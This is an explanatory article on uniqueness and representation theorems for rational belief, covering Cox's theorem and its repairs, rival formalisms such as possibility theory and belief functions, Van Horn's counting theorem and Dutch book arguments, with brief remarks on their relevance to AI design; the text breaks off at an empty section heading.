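# Uniqueness theorems for rational belief and their use in AI design

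## What is a uniqueness theorem for rational belief?

A uniqueness theorem for rational belief is a mathematical proof that only one scheme for representing and revising beliefs meets certain standards of rationality. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have proved many such theorems since the 1920s. Most of them support probability theory. Those that also cover action support expected utility, the rule of choosing the option whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. Some related theorems allow rival schemes but limit how much better a rival can do. AI researchers are interested in these results because anyone who builds a machine to reason under uncertainty has to choose a scheme for it, and because the theorems might support predictions about very capable machines, regardless of who builds them.

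Belief can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. She believes this more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence or, as Titelbaum notes in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a degree of confidence. They usually write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Sophia can report that she is surer of one thing than of another, but few people find a figure like 0.83 by introspection. The number comes from theory, and the theorems are partly meant to justify using one.

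A formalism is a mathematical scheme for representing beliefs or preferences, together with rules for combining and revising them. Probability theory is the best-known formalism for credences. Two of its rules are that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, and that the credence in "A and B" equals the credence in B multiplied by the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. Other formalisms record a belief as a range, say from 0.2 to 0.8, or merely rank propositions from less to more believable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing a formalism may make it impossible to express some questions that seemed interesting beforehand.

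The proofs start from axioms, which are assumptions the reader must accept or reject without proof. A typical axiom is that a rational person who is more confident of A than of B, and more confident of B than of C, is more confident of A than of C. It contains no numbers, and a reader can judge it without knowing any probability theory. The method is appealing because it derives a strong conclusion from axioms that are supposed to be modest.

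### Existence and uniqueness

Many of these results are representation theorems, which prove that anything satisfying certain axioms can be described by a given kind of mathematical object. The pattern comes from the theory of measurement, which Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divided into two problems. Suppose we can compare objects only by putting them on a balance, singly or together. The representation problem is to show that we can assign numbers to the objects so that heavier objects get larger numbers and two objects together get the sum of their separate numbers. Once this is proved, arithmetic on the numbers yields true conclusions about the objects.

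Proving that a numerical representation exists can be trivial. Suppes and Zinnes point out that any finite collection of objects and relations has the same structure as some numerical system, provided one allows sufficiently odd relations between the numbers. A representation is worth having when the numerical relations are simple and familiar, like "greater than" and "plus". The same goes for representations of belief and preference. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among lotteries. There are uncountably many lotteries over even a short list of prizes, but if the preferences obey the theorem's axioms, one number per prize is enough to encode all of those preferences.

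The other problem is uniqueness, or how many descriptions of the required kind exist. The uniqueness clause of a representation theorem states how far the axioms fix the description. Luce and Narens (1984) describe it as specifying the entire class of assignments that serve equally well. When one counts the people in a room, there is only one right number. When one weighs a sack of flour, the number is fixed once one chooses a unit, such as pounds or kilograms. Measuring temperature on an everyday thermometer requires two choices, the size of the degree and the position of zero.

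Suppose the temperature is 10, 20 and 25 degrees Celsius on three successive days. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 converts these to 50, 68 and 77 degrees Fahrenheit. The second day was twice as hot as the first in Celsius but 1.36 times as hot in Fahrenheit, so the ratio depends on the scale. On both scales, however, the second day was hotter than the first, and the first rise was twice the second (10 degrees against 5, or 18 against 9). Mathematicians call temperature "unique up to" a choice of unit and zero, meaning that any two acceptable scales differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. A statement is about temperature itself only if converting between these scales doesn't change whether it is true. Suppes and Zinnes put utility, the number that measures how much an agent wants something, in the same class. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an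 introduction to the subject for readers interested in AI, concludes that one could double all of an agent's utilities, or add a million to each, and predict exactly the same behaviour.

Credences have a freedom of this kind as well. Bookmakers prefer odds to probabilities, and the conversion is odds = p/(1 − p), so probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become odds of 1, 3 and 9. The conversion preserves the order of credences and changes only the form of the rules for combining them. If a proposition has probability p and odds a, its negation has probability 1 − p and odds 1/a. If two independent events have probabilities p and q, and odds a and b, the probability of both is pq and the odds of both are ab/(1 + a + b). For example, the probability that two fair coins both land heads is 1/4 and the odds are 1/3, which express the same belief.

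No argument from the structure of belief could favour one of these scales over the other, and careful statements of the theorems allow for this. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from a demand for consistency with logic. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, stresses that it shows only that degrees of belief are isomorphic to probabilities, which means that a one-to-one translation carries the structure of one into the other. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) likewise derives the sum and product rules as unique "up to regraduations", that is, up to a relabelling of the scale. Similarly, Luce and Narens (1983) observe that certain quantities that classical physics expresses as products could just as well be expressed as sums, by taking logarithms.

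Relabelling probabilities as odds changes the scale more than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, because equal steps in probability are not equal steps in odds. It works only because the rules change along with the numbers. If certainty must get the number 1, and the number for "A or B" must be the sum of the numbers for A and B whenever they exclude each other, then on a rich enough set of propositions only the probabilities themselves meet both requirements. How unique a representation is therefore depends on what is held fixed.

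### Characterisation, dominance and optimality

Writers on rationality use the word "unique" for results of different strength. A characterisation is a proof that only one formalism, up to relabelling, satisfies a list of axioms. For example, Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, starts from the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and asks how to extend it from certainty to degrees of plausibility. He sets four requirements, each of which preserves some feature of the logic. One is that adding irrelevant information to the premises leaves the plausibility of a conclusion unchanged. He does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared, but he proves that they must behave exactly like probabilities that are fractions of whole numbers. A characterisation gives a reader who rejects one of its axioms no reason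 to accept the formalism, and it does not show that anything bad happens to an agent who violates an axiom.

Dominance results supply the missing penalty. A choice is dominated if a single available alternative would have been better however the world turned out. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three apples fewer than if she had not traded. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing how much Alice likes oranges. The general claim is that if no consistent rate of exchange between fruits makes sense of a person's trades, then some other series of trades would have left that person with at least as much of every fruit and more of at least one.

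Arguments of this form rule out only inconsistency. Alice may value an orange at two apples or at ten, and dominance gives no reason to prefer either value. The theorist must also prove the converse, that agents who follow the favoured formalism are not dominated. If every possible policy were dominated, being dominated would be no reason to reject any of them.

An optimality result is weaker in one respect, because a rival may do better, but it limits how much better. Suppose eight forecasters each announce a probability of rain every day and receive a penalty of log₂(1/p) points, where p is the probability they gave to what then happened. A probability of one half means a penalty of 1 point, and one quarter means 2 points. A forecaster's total penalty over a season is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability they gave to the whole record of wet and dry days. Now suppose a ninth forecaster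 gives every possible record the average of the probabilities the other eight give it. That average is at least one eighth of the highest of the eight probabilities, because the other seven can't be negative. Since each halving of the probability adds 1 point, the ninth forecaster finishes at most 3 points behind the best of the eight, however long they forecast, without knowing in advance which of them would be best.

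The guarantee is only relative to the eight, so if they all forecast badly, the ninth may too. Many methods can also be optimal in this sense, because a forecaster who trusted some of the eight more than others would have a similar guarantee with slightly different ceilings.

### What the theorem makes unique

A true uniqueness result may fix only the rules for combining credences and leave the credences themselves open. Cox's theorem is a result of this kind. If one forecaster gives rain a credence of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both obey the rule that the two must add up to 1, so the theorem gives neither forecaster a reason to change their credences.

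Other theorems concern the numbers an observer can assign to a particular agent based on the agent's choices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of one. A longer list of options would narrow the gap. Savage's theorem, which recovers both credences and utilities from preferences, closes it by assuming preferences over an extremely rich set of options. Such a theorem establishes a unique description of a given agent, so two agents with opposite opinions can each have a unique description.

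The most ambitious claim is that a given body of evidence warrants exactly one credence in each proposition, whoever is considering it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap pursued this for years, hoping that the meanings of the words in a language would determine a single function from evidence to degree of confirmation. Van Horn recounts that Carnap proposed one function but declined to claim that it was the only adequate one, and later replaced it with a family of functions that differ in the value of a parameter.

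Van Horn's theorem gives specific numbers. To find the credence in A given a premise, take all the true-or-false assignments that satisfy the premise and calculate the fraction that make A true. If the premise is "A or B", three assignments satisfy it and two of them make A true, so the credence in A is 2/3. Carnap had rejected this same function, and an example shows why someone might. Suppose ten separate symbols stand for "the first raven is black", "the second raven is black" and so on, and no premise connects them. After nine black ravens, the credence that the tenth is black is still 1/2, because the tenth is black in one of the two remaining assignments. Van Horn holds that any connection between the ravens belongs in the premise. He leaves open whether all background knowledge can be put in that form, which matters a great deal for a reasoner that has to learn from experience.

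### The example of computability

The appeal of a uniqueness theorem to an AI designer is easiest to see in the theory of computation, where mathematicians found something like one. In the 1930s, several mathematicians wanted an exact definition of what a person can calculate by following instructions, with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. Alonzo Church proposed two definitions, one in terms of recursive functions and one in terms of repeated substitution. Alan Turing proposed an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) relates that Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that these very different definitions cover exactly the same functions, and that later proposals turned out to cover the same ones. A programmer can therefore choose a general-purpose language for its convenience, since no other language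 would make more functions computable. *On Formalism Freeness* (Kennedy, 2012) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel's 1946 remark that this was a definition "not depending on the formalism chosen". Gödel contrasted it with provability, where any exact system of proof leads to further axioms that are just as evident as the old ones but lie outside the system.

If rational belief were like computability, a designer could choose among formalisms the way one chooses among models of computation, and a proof about safe behaviour in one formalism might carry over to the others. One could also hope to learn something about machines that nobody has built yet. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an advanced AI should care which decision theory is popular in textbooks, and looks to the theorems for an answer that does not depend on academic fashion.

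Agreement among the definitions of calculability shows only that they are all right or all wrong, and the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all of them. An earlier hope, that the calculable functions were just the primitive recursive functions logicians had introduced in 1923, ended within a few years, when Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that was not primitive recursive. Gödel found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory until he saw Turing's, which rested on a direct analysis of what a human being does when calculating. More recent logicians have turned such analyses into axioms and derived versions of the thesis from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a proof convinces only those who already accept that the axioms give a satisfactory account of calculation, and the same objection applies to axioms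 about belief.

The rival definitions of computability proved to be equivalent, so nobody had to give one up, but some rival ways of representing rational belief are not equivalent. Probabilities can be translated into odds and back, but no translation recovers a range from 0.2 to 0.8 from a single credence of 0.5. A theorem in favour of single numbers therefore has to show that ranges break some axiom, and a defender of ranges will then ask why anyone should accept that axiom.

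## Does consistency with logic force the rules of probability?

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published the best-known argument that anyone who extends logic to degrees of belief must end up with probability theory. Many statisticians held that probabilities were only long-run frequencies, such as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, and saw no reason why rules for frequencies should also govern confidence in a proposition that is simply true or false. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, presents Cox's theorem as the reply to them, because it derives the same rules from requirements on reasoning without mentioning frequencies. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined programming a robot to reason this way, claims in *Probability Theory* (1996) that once real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, only one set of rules for inference is left,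 and that any conflicting rule violates an elementary requirement of consistency.

### Cox's assumptions

Cox's argument concerns propositions that are definitely true or false, such as "Jim is over six feet tall", not vague ones such as "Jim is tall". He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a real number. This assumption excludes ranges such as 0.2 to 0.8, and it implies that one can compare the plausibility of any two propositions.

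Cox also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" is some function S of the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" is some function F of the plausibility of A given that B is true and the plausibility of B. In probability theory S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is xy, but he assumed neither formula.

F cannot use only the separate plausibilities of A and B, as a coin toss shows. If A and B are both "heads", each has plausibility 1/2 and so does "A and B". If A is "heads" and B is "tails", the separate plausibilities are the same, but "A and B" is impossible. Van Horn goes through the other combinations of inputs and eliminates most of them with examples like this, leaving four. He admits that he has no compelling reason to prefer Cox's, except that it is the simplest and nobody seems to have objected to it. Jaynes defends it intuitively by arguing that a reasoner can first ask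 whether B is true and then whether A is true given B, since A no longer matters if B is false.

### The derivation

Take three propositions A, B and C. Let z be the plausibility of C, y the plausibility of B given C, and x the plausibility of A given both B and C. One way to reach "A and B and C" is to combine B with C and then add A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Another is to combine A with B on the supposition of C, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. The two groupings are logically the same proposition, so a consistent reasoner gives them the same plausibility:

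F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Mathematicians call a function with this property associative. Addition and multiplication are both associative. János Aczél proved that if F is associative, continuous, and strictly increasing in both inputs, then some change of scale turns it into addition. Taking exponentials then turns addition into multiplication. For example, the rule for combining odds, ab/(1 + a + b), becomes a product when a/(1 + a) replaces a and b/(1 + b) replaces b. On the multiplicative scale, certain truth gets 1, certain falsehood gets 0, and the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of A given B multiplied by that of B. Cox assumed that F was twice differentiable, which is stronger than continuity. Van Horn points out that Cox also tacitly assumed that F was strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

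The product rule does not yet fix the scale. If every plausibility were the square of a probability, one head would get 1/4 and two heads 1/16, and the product rule would still hold. The assumption about negation removes this freedom. Let y now be the rescaled plausibility of B and x that of "A and B", so that A given B has plausibility x/y. There are two routes to the plausibility of "B and not A". The direct one multiplies y by the plausibility of "not A" given B, which is S(x/y). The indirect one starts from "not both A and B", whose plausibility is S(x). Since "not B" implies "not both", its plausibility given "not both" is S(y)/S(x), and the plausibility of B given "not both" is therefore S(S(y)/S(x)). Equating the routes gives

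y · S(x/y) = S(x) · S(S(y)/S(x))

For a fair die, let B be "even" and A be "above four". Then y is 1/2 and x is 1/6, because only a six is both. If S(x) is 1 − x, each side of the equation equals 1/3, the probability of a two or a four. Since "not not A" is A, S must also satisfy S(S(x)) = x. The only solutions that meet both conditions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is a positive number. For example, m is 1/2 if plausibilities are squared probabilities. Raising all plausibilities to the power m turns S into 1 − x and leaves the product rule intact. The rule for "or" needs no further assumption, because "A or B" is the negation of "neither A nor B".

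This last step requires S to be continuous and decreasing. Cox again assumed that S was twice differentiable. Van Horn assumes only that "not A" never becomes more plausible when A does, and he derives continuity from an assumption about which plausibilities can occur. Most earlier writers on the theorem had overlooked the need for such an assumption.

### Halpern's counterexample

The regrouping argument proves associativity of F only for numbers x, y and z that are the plausibilities in some chain of propositions, but Aczél's result requires it for all numbers in the range. If an agent has opinions about only finitely many propositions, most of those numbers never occur as plausibilities, and Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that Cox's theorem can then fail.

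His example has twelve possible states of the world, in four groups of three. Each state has a weight, and the plausibility of one set of states given another is the share of the second set's weight that falls in the first. The exception is that when the second set includes all three states of the last group, a tiny weight δ moves from that group's first state to its second. In a group with weights 3, 2 and 6, the first state given the first two has plausibility 3/5, the first two given all three have 5/11, and the first given all three has 3/11. So F(3/5, 5/11) must be 3/11. The other groups fix three more values.

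| Relative weights in the group | Value that F must take |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

When F combines 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, the result depends on how they are grouped. Combining the last two first gives F(3/5, 5/19), which is (3 − δ)/19, while combining the first two first gives F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19. F is therefore not associative, and Halpern proves that no relabelling turns these plausibilities into probabilities. Yet no contradiction arises within the agent's beliefs, because no chain of propositions in the example has those three fractions as its successive plausibilities. Requiring smooth functions doesn't rule out the example, since Halpern can choose an F that is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive inputs, and S is 1 −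 x. The plausibilities on any one supposition add up to 1, and only the connection between beliefs on different suppositions breaks the rules of probability.

Halpern at first thought that Cox had missed the problem, but acknowledges in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox explicitly assumed in 1946 that F is associative for all numbers. Halpern thinks this assumption weakens the theorem's appeal, because it restricts F on numbers that are not the plausibility of anything. Cox also needed the negation equation to hold for all numbers. Halpern finds this assumption hard to regard as natural, and almost nobody had discussed it.

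The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density assumption. Under this assumption, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of propositions whose successive plausibilities come as close to those numbers as one likes. This excludes the counterexample, but also every finite domain. Terenin and Draper (2015) observe in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that a theorem with this assumption does not cover a roll of two fair dice. The dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so no event can have a probability between 0 and 1/36, even given another event.

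### Repairs to the theorem

One of Halpern's own repairs is to add an unlimited number of irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, to fill the gaps between plausibilities. The drawback is that the agent then needs opinions about all of these events.

His other repair requires the agent to use the same F and S in every domain. Suppose that, besides the twelve states, the agent considers an urn of 19 balls, of which 11 are wooden, 5 of the wooden ones are painted, and 3 of the painted wooden ones carry a number. If the agent's plausibilities match these proportions, they are 3/5 for a painted wooden ball being numbered, 5/11 for a wooden ball being painted, and 11/19 for a ball being wooden. Regrouping them forces F to be associative at those values, and the F from the counterexample is not. Each domain can be finite, as long as there are enough domains.

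Van Horn makes a similar assumption, which he calls universality. He defends it by comparison with logic, arguing that mathematics would have made little progress if every new subject had needed its own rules of deduction. He adds that a single finite domain can produce a continuum of plausibilities, because the information can vary while the propositions stay the same. For example, if we know only that a point lies on the outline of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle becomes taller relative to its width.

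Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin avoid universality. As Van Horn describes their version, they assume refinability, which means roughly that one can split a possibility into finer ones without changing existing plausibilities. They also replace the assumption about "not A" with the assumption that, if A and B exclude each other, the plausibility of "A or B" is a strictly increasing function of the plausibilities of A and B. Terenin and Draper list other repairs, including one by Kevin Knuth and John Skilling that relies on symmetries and covers finite domains, and one by Maurice Dupré and Frank Tipler that assumes a rescaling condition so strong that the theorem becomes trivial to prove.

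Terenin and Draper's own axiom requires any theory of uncertainty that can handle a situation to handle independent repetitions of it too. For example, an agent with beliefs about one die must be able to extend them to two. This axiom also rules out the counterexample, because one can build the missing chain by taking 3/5 from one copy of the twelve states, 5/11 from another and 11/19 from a third.

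Halpern still objects that every version he knew of rules out a scale of belief with finitely many steps, such as "impossible, unlikely, even, likely, certain". This restriction is easy to accept for a machine meant to reason about any subject. A long run of heads becomes less plausible with every toss, and a five-step scale soon has no lower step left except "impossible". But this argument depends on the range of problems a reasoner will meet, and a reasoner with a narrow job can be consistent with a finite scale. The practical harm may also be small. Halpern's agent departs from probability theory by a tiny amount δ, and he conjectures that every function meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probability. He thinks there are many other justifications for probability and does not conclude that anyone should abandon it.

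### Combining by the minimum

Requiring F to be strictly increasing excludes a serious rival, a rule that sets the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of F's two inputs instead of their product. Taking the minimum is continuous, and it is associative because the smallest of three numbers is the same however one pairs them. Van Horn notes that if F need only be nondecreasing, the minimum is consistent with all his requirements.

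Taking the smaller of two plausibilities leads to possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade helped to develop. In that theory each case has a degree of possibility, at least one case has degree 1, and a proposition is as possible as its most possible case. Suppose a doctor considers flu fully possible, pneumonia possible to degree 0.6 and malaria to degree 0.2. The theory usually describes a proposition by two numbers, its own possibility and that of its negation. Since one of the two is always 1, a single scale can hold both. On this scale a proposition gets half its possibility if that possibility is below 1, and otherwise 1 minus half the possibility of its negation. Flu then gets 0.7, "not flu" 0.3, pneumonia 0.3 and malaria 0.1. If a test rules out flu, pneumonia becomes fully possible and its plausibility rises to 0.9. The plausibility of pneumonia before the test is the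 smaller of 0.9 (pneumonia given "not flu") and 0.3 ("not flu"), and S, which gives the plausibility of a negation, is 1 − x throughout.

No rescaling can turn these numbers into probabilities. "Pneumonia" and "pneumonia or malaria" both get 0.3 although malaria has not been ruled out, whereas any probability above zero for malaria would make the second proposition more probable. The two tie because F is the minimum. Even if pneumonia were certain given "not flu", its plausibility before the test would still be 0.3, but a strictly increasing F would have raised it. Cox's requirement that F be twice differentiable also excludes the minimum, because its graph has a crease where the two inputs are equal, but that is a poor reason to reject a theory of belief.

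Van Horn says that strict increase matches many people's intuitions, but he admits that others disagree. Whether to require it seems to depend on what the numbers are for. If a plan has ten independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 35% of the time, as the product rule predicts, while the minimum gives 90%. A doctor who only ranks diagnoses by how surprising they are is not using frequencies, and the minimum needs only the ranking.

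### Shafer's objection

The statistician Glenn Shafer rejects the assumption that one number can describe a state of belief. If a coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, a credence of 1/2 in heads reflects a great deal of balanced evidence. For most people, a credence of 1/2 in life around the star Sirius, an example Shafer uses, would reflect no evidence. Shafer therefore records a degree of belief in a proposition and a separate degree of doubt, which is the belief in its negation. Both might be 0.5 for the coin, but both are 0 for life around Sirius.

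The objection also applies to the function S. Strong evidence against life around Sirius would leave the belief at 0 and raise the doubt to, say, 0.9. The same belief in a proposition could then occur with different beliefs in its negation, so no function S could determine the second from the first.

Shafer also argues that equal probabilities cannot represent ignorance consistently. Life gets probability 1/2 if the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". Van Horn answers that the two lists represent different information, an argument he believes to be Jaynes's. The longer list omits "life but no planets", so a person who uses it knows that life needs a planet.

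Defenders of probability can also say that the difference between ignorance and balanced evidence appears in other credences. Suppose one urn is known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls, while in another every proportion of white balls is equally credible. The credence that the first ball drawn will be white is 1/2 for both. After someone draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back, the credence that the next ball will be white stays at 1/2 for the first urn and rises to 2/3 for the second. Probability theory can therefore express how much evidence supports a credence, but only by giving exact credences to the possible proportions, and Shafer can ask what evidence supports those. Van Horn concedes that there are too many ways to represent ignorance by probabilities and no wide agreement on which is right. He also defends single numbers on practical grounds, as the simplest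 option and the one that allows decisions by expected utility.

Shafer's theory also has a uniqueness argument. Van Horn reports that Philippe Smets proposed requirements that necessarily lead to belief functions, the name for Shafer's pairs of numbers. A uniqueness proof is therefore no reason to prefer probability until one has compared the two sets of axioms. Halpern notes that even Jaynes admitted, in an appendix, that plausibilities that cannot all be ranked against one another might be a reasonable alternative.

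### Van Horn's theorem of 2017

In his later theorem, Van Horn tries to do without the disputed assumptions. There is no F or S, no density assumption, and no assumption that plausibilities are numbers. A single function gives the plausibility of a conclusion on a premise, both of them formulas of ordinary true-or-false logic, and it has no other source of information. He imposes four requirements on it:

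- **Equivalence.** Replacing the premise by a logically equivalent one changes nothing, and neither does replacing the conclusion by one that is equivalent given the premise.
- **Definition.** Adding a definition of a new symbol to the premise does not affect conclusions that don't mention the symbol.
- **Irrelevance.** Adding a consistent statement that shares no symbols with the premise or the conclusion changes nothing.
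- **Strict order.** If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

He uses these to derive the previous section's counting rule, under which a plausibility is, up to relabelling, the number of truth assignments that satisfy both the premise and the conclusion divided by the number that satisfy the premise.

The earlier example, with "A or B" as the premise, shows how the proof works. We introduce new symbols T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the three cases: both are true, only A is true, or only B is true. By the definition requirement, adding these definitions to the premise doesn't change the plausibility of A. The longer premise is logically equivalent to saying that exactly one of T₁, T₂ and T₃ is true, that A means "T₁ or T₂", and that B means "T₁ or T₃". We can therefore replace the conclusion A by "T₁ or T₂". A and B now occur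 only in their own definitions, so the definition requirement lets us delete those definitions. The plausibility of A given "A or B" therefore equals the plausibility of "T₁ or T₂" given that exactly one of T₁, T₂ and T₃ is true.

Every problem with three cases, two of them favourable, reduces to this form, so the plausibility depends only on the counts. Adding an irrelevant statement can multiply both counts by any whole number, so two cases out of three must have the same plausibility as four out of six. Because the ordering is strict, different fractions have different plausibilities, and A gets 2/3.

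Without strict order, the proof would allow a function with only three values, "true", "false" and "unknown", which meets the other requirements. Possibility theory gives the same answers when every case the premise allows is fully possible, so strict order excludes that theory here, as it did in Cox's theorem. In a comment on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's post about the result, a reader objects that strict order is a strong assumption because it gives every logically possible world a credence above zero. The reply there is that a premise provides no basis for giving zero credence to a world it does not rule out.

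None of the requirements includes the principle of indifference, which is to treat the cases as equally plausible. Van Horn derives it, mostly from the definition requirement. Suppose a biased reasoner gives every symbol a plausibility of 0.7, independently of the rest, which meets the other three requirements. Now let C be a new name for "not A". The case where A is true and C false has weight 0.7 × 0.3, and the case where A is false and C true has weight 0.3 × 0.7, so both have weight 0.21. The plausibility of A has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 just because its negation was given a name, and only equal weights prevent such changes for every new definition.

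So Van Horn does prove indifference, but in a setting where credences can depend only on the premise. Someone who gives A a credence of 0.7 because similar propositions have usually turned out true is relying on information outside the premise. Van Horn's answer is to add that information to the premise. For example, if the premise describes ten hidden states, exactly one of which is actual, and makes A true in seven of them, counting states gives A a probability of 0.7.

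He treats learning from experience the same way. In his premise, he lists the possible proportions of black ravens and assigns an equal number of hidden states to each. If the list is fine enough, the credence that the tenth raven is black after nine black ones is about 10/11, instead of the 1/2 in the earlier example. A premise that assigned more hidden states to some proportions than to others would give a different credence again, and all of these premises satisfy the four requirements.

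## Do betting losses and inaccuracy force the rules of probability?

Rejecting one of Cox's axioms does not leave a person worse off, but two other arguments try to show that breaking the rules of probability does. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the agent is incoherent. According to the first argument, the agent would accept bets that together lose money whatever the weather. According to the second, some other pair of credences is closer to the truth than the agent's, whatever the weather.

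### The Dutch book theorem

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. It assumes that an agent with credence p in a proposition considers p dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. The agent in the example pays $0.60 for a ticket on rain and $0.60 for a ticket on no rain. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays $1.20, collects $1 and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss.

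Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. An agent that gives a proposition a negative credence will pay someone to take a ticket on it, and must also pay out if the proposition is true. An agent that gives "rain or no rain" a credence of 0.9 will sell a ticket on it for $0.90, then have to pay out $1 whatever the weather. The last axiom is the addition rule for "A or B" when A and B can't both be true. Separate tickets on A and B together pay the same as a single ticket on "A or B". If the agent prices the pair differently from the single ticket, a bookmaker can sell the agent the more expensive version and buy the cheaper one from it.

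In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that nobody can exploit coherent credences in this way. By a coherent agent's own credences, every ticket at its price has an average gain of zero, so any finite set of these bets does too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain. Hájek stresses that the argument needs the converse too, as dominance arguments always do.

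*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* raises the same problem with the example of someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It treats probabilities as whatever numbers an agent must multiply its utilities by to avoid dominated choices.

### Are credences betting prices?

The agent could refuse to bet or might never meet a bookmaker. It might even profit from its incoherence. If someone buys both tickets from it for $1.20, it pays out $1 and gains $0.20 whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Hájek with this "Czech book" and with the answer that a sensible agent accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent can therefore also take a sure gain when someone offers it one, but only an incoherent agent would accept every bet in a set that guarantees a loss.

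Many defenders, following Ramsey, treat the loss as a symptom of an inconsistency in how the agent values things. The two tickets together pay exactly $1 whatever the weather. The agent values them at $1.20 when described as two tickets, but at $1 when described as a guaranteed dollar. Refusing to bet prevents the loss but leaves the agent with two valuations of the same thing.

This version still ties credences to prices, but the two can differ. A farmer whose crop will fail without rain might pay $0.70 for a ticket on no rain despite having a credence of 0.6 in no rain, because the ticket works as insurance. Schwarz describes propositions that would become false if the agent bet on them, so even a confident agent should pay little for the ticket. One remedy is to state the prizes in utility instead of dollars. But Hájek notes that utility is usually defined through a representation theorem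 about preferences, which already yields probabilities and would make the Dutch book unnecessary.

Logical truths cause a different difficulty. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formula is either logically true or logically false, has no idea which, and gives it a credence of 0.5. If it is logically true, selling a ticket on it for $0.50 is a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the mathematician would be more rational to guess 0 or 1, since 0.5 reflects the evidence. The theorem therefore suits a person or a computer with limited time less well than an ideal reasoner that knows all of logic.

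### Are bets that are fair singly also fair together?

The loss in the example requires the agent to buy both tickets. The argument therefore assumes that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values, an assumption philosophers call the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because he would then risk having to walk home.

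The principle can also fail when small sums don't matter to the agent. Once it holds the ticket on rain, it can see that buying the other will turn a gamble into a certain loss of $0.20. Schwarz asks why an agent that cares about the net result of all its transactions should make each one. A defender can reply that an agent that averages the pair's payoffs, weighted by its credences, gets 0.6 × $1 + 0.6 × $1 = $1.20 and buys both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why an incoherent agent must calculate this way, and how much of probability theory the calculation presupposes. The argument is most convincing for an agent that prices many small bets separately, such as a program that posts odds automatically, because it never considers the bets together.

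The principle is even weaker for infinite sets of bets. Hájek recounts an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God expels her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each further piece is worth taking, whatever else she takes, but taking all of them gets her expelled. This matters because a Dutch book argument for extending the addition rule to infinitely many propositions needs infinitely many bets. De Finetti himself denied that rationality requires that extension.

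### Updating on evidence

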